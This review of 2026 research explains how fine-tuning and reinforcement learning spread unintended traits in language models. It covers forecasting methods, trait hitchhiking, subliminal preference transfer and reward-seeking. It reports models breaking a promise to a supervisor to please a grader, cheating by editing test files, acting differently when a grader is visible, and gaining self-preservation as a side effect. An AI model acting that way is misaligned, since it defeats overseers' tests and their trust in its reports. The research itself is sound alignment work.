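Hunter, Terry and colleagues compared all of these approaches on the same results in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They chose 24 propensities, including power-seeking, cooperation, spitefulness and claiming to be sentient, and wrote at least 100 test questions for each. They then pushed a model towards one propensity at a time and measured how the other 23 changed. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

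They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced each trait in up to four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- eight examples in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with the score for the trait as the reward

The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the intended trait hardly changed in them. In the remaining 216, the average effect on the other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the intended one.

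Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the observed effects. To calculate it, list the n effects in order of size, do the same for the forecasts, and let d be the difference between an effect's places in the two lists. If there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose training changes four traits by 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, and the forecasts were 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The forecaster has swapped the top two, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores −1, and random guesses average 0. The measure ignores size, so it doesn't penalise these forecasts for being much too small.

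The table shows how well each source of forecasts predicted the side effects of fine-tuning.

| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best versions | about 0.35 |
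| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

If effects and forecasts both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.71 means that the forecaster picks the larger of two effects about 76% of the time. At a correlation of 0.35 the figure is 62%, and guessing gives 50%.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Two runs with different random seeds might not agree perfectly with each other, so nobody knows how close 0.71 is to the best possible score.

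### Why other models are the best guide

All three models trained on the same examples, so their agreement suggests that the side effects depend largely on the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to build 6,575 small training sets, each of which makes a model with 1.7 billion parameters more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. When they trained five other models on these sets, 72% of the sets raised the same behaviour in all five. The figure was only 53% for sets whose effects AI judges had failed to predict, so results from other models are less reliable when a developer would need them most.

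System prompts can also be used to forecast the effects of fine-tuning, and they take much less compute than fine-tuning other models. For the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, putting examples in the prompt predicted these effects nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.16 for the finished version. A developer therefore can't assume that showing a chatbot some examples has the same side effects as training it on them.

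Much of what these methods predict has little to do with the trait being trained. Averaging the effects of training on all the other traits gave a correlation of 0.58, as high as the system prompt gave. Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more often, show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests, whichever trait the researchers were trying to induce. These shifts had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the finished model and its base version. One interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

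The effects of fine-tuning also depend on which model wrote the training text. In a related experiment on an earlier version of the data, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on other models' answers, which were not written to show any particular trait. In two cases, Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, strongly in one and clearly in the other. In a third case, the movement was no greater than chance would produce.

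### Forecasts from reading the data

Claude Opus 5.5 read the test questions and scoring rules and forecast every side effect without seeing any results. In some versions of the task, the researchers told it to assume a particular theory, such as that training settles on the simplest feature that fits the data, or that training shifts the Assistant's persona. The correlations between its forecasts and the results ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than Claude's own judgement. This tests the theories only as Claude applied them, but none is yet precise enough to produce a number without someone's judgement.

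The models correctly predicted the direction of changes in themselves 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. They showed no sign of having private knowledge of how training would affect them.

For the comparison with human psychology, Claude matched each trait to the nearest human one and assumed traits that go together in people would rise together in models. Its predictions were better, at 0.41, for the pairs of traits most strongly correlated in people. They failed badly for cooperation. Training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable, less caring towards the user and more punitive, the opposite of what the human evidence suggests.

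People find the task hard as well. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the study's training sets and choose which of the eight behaviours each set would produce. Many sets increased several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct, so random choices would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

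These scores overstate the forecasters' skill. About 67% of the sets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. On only the behaviour each set was built to produce, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Larger models did not always forecast better than smaller ones.

Training on past results may improve such forecasts. In one small project, researchers taught a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the answers it would give after fine-tuning on various kinds of bad advice. It beat simple averages on kinds of advice it had not seen. The researchers could not test it on truly surprising effects because they could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

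### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

Hunter and colleagues found some side effects that matter for safety. They measured effects in standard deviations of a trait's scores across individual answers, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations on average. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and training for rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. These increases appeared in all three models.

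In fine-tuning, the effect of training for trait A on trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of training for B on A. So, for example, training a model for self-preservation and seeing which harmless traits rise is a poor way to find the harmless traits that increase self-preservation when trained.

These results partly support the persona selection model. Traits tended to move together in three groups that were nearly the same in every model. The first group contains narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user move together, while punitiveness moves in the opposite direction. The third contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

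The strong form of the persona model fits the results less well. On this view, inducing a trait selects a character who has it, and the character's other traits follow, so the method of inducing it should hardly matter. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had rather different side effects. The theory could explain this by the text each method used. Fine-tuning trained the model to copy answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, while reinforcement learning strengthened the model's own answers, so the two methods gave the model different evidence about the Assistant. If that explanation is right, knowing which trait was induced is not enough to forecast the side effects.

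### Imitating training without doing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute. They ran the training examples through the unmodified model, recorded its internal activity at the end of each example and took the average, h. They then asked the model the test questions while adding αh to its activity at every layer, where α sets the strength. If the examples share a hidden tendency, the average may contain it, and adding the average may bring it out.

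The training sets were meant to make Qwen3-14B favour a particular animal, politician or place without mentioning it. The table shows how often the model named the favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

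The forecast was close for pandas and the UK, in the right direction but far too small for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, which a forecaster could not pick without already knowing the answer. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but these results don't yet show that it can replace fine-tuning.

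### A straight line between two subjects

A developer who trains a model on medical questions will measure its behaviour on medical questions anyway. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether that measurement can predict the model's behaviour on other subjects. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine, using many training settings. For each run, they recorded the rate of bad answers on the training subject and on several others.

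The two rates fall close to a straight line after a probit transform. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 16% is about −1. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. The line is

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

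Suppose earlier runs gave α = −0.5 and β = 0.6 for predicting the home-repair rate from the medical rate. If a new model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the probit of that rate is about 1, and the line gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1. Converting 0.1 back to a percentage gives a forecast of 54% unsafe answers on home-repair questions. If the medical rate were 50%, the forecast would be 31%.

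R² measures the fit as the share of the variation that the line accounts for. With all five models pooled, R² was at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of subjects. But the step sizes covered a millionfold range, so the runs included models that had learned almost nothing and others that had learned the behaviour almost completely. This wide spread makes a high R² easier to reach.

When one model was left out and predicted from the other four, which is a harder test, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. R² compares the errors with how much the rates vary, so it can be very low for a model whose rates barely change. In the worst case R² was −6.81, although the error was only 14 points. With an error of 10 points, a developer can use the forecast as a warning that unsafe advice will spread, but not to certify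 that it will be rare.

### Why the choice of layers changes the line

Developers often use weight decay or low-rank adapters to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, neither changed the slope β by more than 0.13 for any pair of subjects. Settings that restrained the training reduced the bad behaviour both on the training subject and elsewhere, so the model moved down the same line.

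Part of the reason may be that these restraints rule out little. At each step, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the step size times the decay strength. Over a standard run of 128 steps, with a step size of 0.00001 and the strongest decay tested, 0.1, the weights shrink by about 0.01% in total. Low-rank adapters restrict the change more, but Soligo and colleagues had already produced broad misalignment with the smallest possible adapter, so the general solution easily fits within one.

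When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the slope for unsafe advice was lower than when they trained all layers. This held for every pair of subjects, with a median reduction of 0.28. They also compared training the last three layers with training the first three, using runs that had reached nearly the same unsafe rate on the training subject. When that rate was at least 50%, training the last three layers gave an unsafe rate on other subjects that was lower by a median of 28 percentage points.

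The cause is unknown. Early layers might be a better place to build features that many subjects share, but when the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the model's activity instead of training it, the middle layers had the strongest effect and the slope showed no trend with depth. The remedy also has limits, since the choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which spread to other subjects nearly in full. Training later layers also gave lower slopes in a reading-comprehension task, so a developer who uses this method to contain bad behaviour may lose useful generalisation too.

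### Estimating the effect of single examples

The methods so far treat a training set as a whole. Data attribution aims to estimate how much each example contributes to a behaviour, which would let a developer forecast the effect of removing that example. Retraining without each example in turn would measure this effect directly, but as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, that usually takes too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the slopes and curvature of the loss.

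At the lowest point of the average loss on n examples, the gradient is zero. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The lowest point moves by some Δθ, to where the gradient of the average loss cancels the extra gradient ε∇ℓ(z). For a small move, the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔθ, where H is the table of curvatures, called the Hessian. So

Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. If φ is a number that measures the behaviour, removing z therefore changes it by about

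(1/n) ∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Suppose a model with one parameter has to fit the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as its loss. The best value is their mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the parameter by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of the other three is 2, so the predicted shift is a quarter too small. The error arises because the formula ignores how removing an example changes the curvature. With 1,000 examples, the predicted shift would be only 0.1% too small.

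Large networks cause more serious problems. For 10 billion parameters, H has 10²⁰ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The loss also has no single lowest point, and some directions have no curvature, so H has no exact inverse. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that for neural networks the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the effect of adjusting the trained network to the new weighting while keeping its outputs and parameters close to their current values. Retraining from the start could reach a different solution.

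Recent tests of influence scores have had mixed results at best. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the test question. If most of the flattering answers in a dataset are also long, for instance, a search for the causes of flattery may select answers for their length. According to the same paper, earlier evaluations on pre-training data did not explicitly check for this. Influence scores are therefore more useful for choosing which examples to investigate than for forecasting the effect of removing them.

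### A named behaviour, a test and past results

These methods can produce a number for a behaviour only after someone has named it. Influence functions need the behaviour written as a formula, φ, and *Concept Influence* (2026) requires φ to be differentiable, so that it has a slope for every parameter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company often writes a fixed test after identifying a failure, and that nobody can test a model in every possible situation.

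The quality of the test also limits the forecast. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers with two sets of rules. They classed 25.4% as unsafe under their own rules, but only 4.3% under the rules from the emergent misalignment work. Models can also behave differently in tests and in ordinary use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what is being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

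The more accurate methods also need calibration runs. Covering every ordered pair of 20 subjects would take 380 lines, although each subject's set of training runs would supply 19 of them. Claude's forecasts needed no such runs, but Hunter and colleagues had to fine-tune the models to find out how far to trust the forecasts.

Asking an AI model for an open list of side effects comes closest to forecasting a behaviour that nobody has named. Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each training set and suggest four possible side effects. For 19% of the sets, a second model judged that none of the four matched the intended behaviour. A developer could use such lists to decide what to test for, but would still have to check which suggested effects are real.

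## Which behaviours reinforcement learning makes more common

A developer who fine-tunes a model on fixed examples can read them before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training, and their scores determine which ones become more likely. A developer forecasting the result would want to know how often the model already shows a behaviour and whether outputs that show it score higher than the rest. In an idealised version of training, those two facts and the amount of training are enough to calculate how common the behaviour becomes.

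### The policy gradient

Researchers call a model that chooses among possible outputs a policy. Suppose it gives output a the probability p(a), and that this output scores r(a). The average score is the sum of p(a)r(a) over all outputs. A small change in the parameters changes each p(a) by p(a) times the change in ln p(a), so the gradient of the average score is

average of r(a)∇ln p(a)

where the average runs over outputs that the model writes itself. This is the policy gradient, and a sample of scored outputs is enough to estimate it. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their changes cancel. Developers usually subtract the average score, which makes the estimate less noisy. The update is then

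change in θ = η × average of A(a)∇ln p(a)

This has the same form as the update in Turner's argument about reward. A(a), the output's score minus the average, is here called the advantage. Outputs that score above average become more likely.

A common reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the answers' scores. If three of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones 0, the average is 0.375. Subtracting the average from each score gives an advantage of 0.625 for the correct answers and −0.375 for the others, and GRPO usually divides both by the standard deviation of the scores. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

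### How fast a trait spreads

Some outputs have a trait that others lack, such as an apologetic tone. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning, each step multiplies the probability of every output by e^(s·r), where r is the output's score and s is the strength of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This change raises the average score more than any other that moves the model equally far from its current probabilities, as measured by KL divergence.

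The rescaling cancels out of the trait's odds, which are the share of outputs with the trait divided by the share without it. If outputs with the trait score r₁ on average and the others score r₀, a small step multiplies the odds by about e^(s(r₁ − r₀)). After many steps whose strengths add up to S,

odds after = odds before × e^(S(r₁ − r₀))

Suppose 10% of outputs have the trait and score 0.6 on average, while the rest score 0.5. The odds that an output has the trait start at 1 to 9. With S = 50, they grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, to 16.5 to 1, so 94% of outputs now have the trait. If the outputs with the trait had scored 0.4 on average instead, their share would have fallen to less than 0.1%.

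This calculation assumes that the difference in score lasts. Suppose 0.6 and 0.5 are the shares of answers with and without the trait that pass a test, and the model learns to pass it either way. If training only removes the failing answers, the trait's share rises from 10% to just 0.06/(0.06 + 0.45), or about 12%. After that, answers with the trait no longer score higher.

Plain gradient steps also act more slowly on rare traits. In the simplest case, one parameter sets the trait's log-odds, and its policy gradient is q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀), where q is the trait's current share. At q = 0.1, the factor q(1 − q) is only 0.09, because few of the sampled outputs have the trait. Raising the share from 10% to 94% then takes step sizes that add up to about 353 instead of 50. A language model's traits need not follow either formula closely, because its outputs share parameters.

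### The Price equation

An exact formula exists for a single step. The biologist George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + average of wΔz

Here z measures how much of the trait an output has, and w is the output's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of wz minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

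The second term, called transmission, covers changes in z for the same output. It is zero when z is a property of the text, since a flattering answer stays flattering however the model changes. It can be nonzero when z measures the network's internal activity, which an update may change even if the text is the same.

In the example, the covariance between the trait and the score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. For a small idealised step of strength s, w is about 1 + sA, so the trait's share rises by about 0.009s. With s = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 0.9 percentage points, and the exact rise is 0.94.

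This calculation holds even if the trait does not cause the higher score. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not target. They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. He selected only for tameness, but the foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

Their first test on a language model used multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test by the end of training. When they were right 25% of the time (chance level with four options) or 10% of the time, they had almost no effect by the end.

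However, following suggestions is a doubtful example of a behaviour that becomes more common without helping to earn reward. The model had only half a billion parameters, and copying a suggested answer that is right half the time may well have been an easier way to earn reward than doing the sum. The habit would then be a shortcut, like identifying a water bird by the water behind it.

The second test tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. The five features with the strongest positive correlation with reward at the start generally became more active, and the five with the strongest negative correlation became less active. The other five, which were uncorrelated with reward, stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the change happened within the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy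 kept improving after that.

Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes in both tests, with a correlation of 0.98 for the internal features. The equation is true by algebra, and calculating w requires the updated model, so the match shows only that a sample of outputs is enough to estimate the terms. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way the feature would move, though not how far, and this is the closest finding to a forecast.

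### Preferences that pass through the scores

A trait can also spread when it isn't visible in any of the scored outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. They gave another model, the judge, a preference for one animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants, and then had it score the lists. The models writing the lists never saw the judge's instructions or any text it wrote.

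Kim and Choi compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They designed 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two before applying any judge. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small; a typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the model's actual answers often hardly changed. When the researchers removed only the part of the scores that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared.

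Covariance explains this too, with a different quantity in place of the trait. For each list, Kim and Choi calculated how much a training step that makes the list more likely also strengthens the preference for elephants. They did this by multiplying two sets of slopes together, as the neural tangent kernel does. If lists with a large value happen to get higher scores, the preference grows, even though the lists contain only numbers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models, which suggests that transfer requires scores that favour lists with the right effect on this network's parameters.

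A developer who searched the training outputs for elephants would find none and might conclude that training could not affect the preference. The same method also passed on more worrying preferences, from judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers.

### Rare and new behaviour

Under the idealised rule, a trait whose frequency starts at exactly zero stays at zero, but a very rare trait can still become common. If one output in a million initially has a trait with the same 0.1 advantage, the trait reaches half of all outputs when S is about 138, which is less than three times the selection in the first example.

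In practice, reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has produced it in training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. If rates stayed constant, a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about 100 times in such a run, while one that occurs once in ten billion would probably never appear.

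However, rates change during training. As a model learns to use new tools or plan over more steps, it can produce behaviour that was practically impossible at the start. Nobody can measure the frequency or advantage of that behaviour in advance, so the formula is least useful for behaviours that depend most on new abilities. Better performance can also change an old trait's advantage, as in the example where the model learned to pass the test both ways.

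### Equal scores for different reasons

Two kinds of reasoning that lead to equally good outputs have the same advantage, so the idealised rule doesn't change the ratio between them. Plain gradient steps do change it, as Geodesic, an AI safety research group, shows with a toy model. The update to each option's score is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the more common of two equally good options grows faster.

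Suppose 6% of a model's attempts come from a motive to help the user and 4% from a motive to please the grader. Attempts from either motive always succeed, and the other 90% fail. If plain gradient steps train the model until it succeeds 99% of the time, about 91% of its attempts will come from the motive to help and about 8% from the motive to please the grader. Under the idealised rule, the shares would be 59% and 40%. Swapping the starting shares would swap the final shares but leave the training scores unchanged.

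When updates use small samples, chance also affects which behaviours become more common. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two equally likely and equally good options often ended up strongly favouring one of them, depending on which they happened to sample early.

Differences in score eventually outweigh the starting point in this model, but that can take a long time. In another example, honest attempts solve 80% of tasks, while cheating always earns full reward. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to make honest attempts, then switches to cheating after enough further training. A developer who tested the model halfway through would see only the honest stage.

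These are toy models with a few options, and Geodesic presents them as aids to intuition. They still give a reason to care about a model's motives before reinforcement learning starts, because the rewards may do nothing to correct those motives later.

### When seeking reward beats many local skills

Turner points out that a model trained on reward need not want reward. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, uses a mathematical model to explore when it would come to want it. In the mathematical model, training takes place in many environments, each a type of task with its own scoring. In each environment, the trained model can either reason about what the grader rewards or use a local skill that works without considering reward. Both methods improve with practice, and practice in one environment may help in others.

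In a single environment, reward-seeking can become more common than other methods if it works better from the start or if the model gets better at it faster. Adding environments favours whichever method transfers better. For example, a trick for one kind of spreadsheet doesn't help with a chess puzzle, but working out what the grader checks may help with both.

For a fixed amount of training, a general strategy gains an advantage over local skills as the number of environments grows. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates, split evenly across its environments, and each update improves a local skill 20 times as much as it improves the general strategy. Every update improves the general strategy, but a local skill improves only in its own environment. With 10 environments, each local skill gets 1,000 updates and improves twice as much as the general strategy. With 100 environments, each local skill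 gets 100 updates, and the general strategy improves five times as much.

*Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its model, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still become dominant if there are enough training environments.

The prediction is awkward for developers, because more varied data is also the standard remedy for shortcuts. But training on varied data favours anything that transfers well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalises across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The forum post's result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills. Its author proposes measuring both in language models before taking the details seriously. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with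 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Setting the grader against the user

When the grader rewards what the developers intend, ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that follows the developers' intentions from one that follows the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models where the grader and users supposedly wanted different things. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes code with the quotation marks that the grader supposedly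 rewards, the model is seeking reward in the sense that matters here.

Putting these claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests. The documents also had to describe two opposed preferences, because in early trials that described only one, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four coding tests.

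They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run without safety training for OpenAI's o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose during the run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The balance between those other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

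In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint was therefore the more honest of the two when, according to the documents, honesty would score well. A developer who ran only that version of the test would have wrongly picked the late checkpoint as the more trustworthy model.

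Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. On short programming problems, one model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

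The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This negative result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. The result is still a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run produces a reward-seeker.

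The behaviour can also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the tasks most open to cheating. The model cheated readily on similar tasks. In safety tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it misbehaved in those tests too when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Unlike the models trained on insecure code, it had learned a habit tied to being graded, which would not have shown up in tests without a visible grader.
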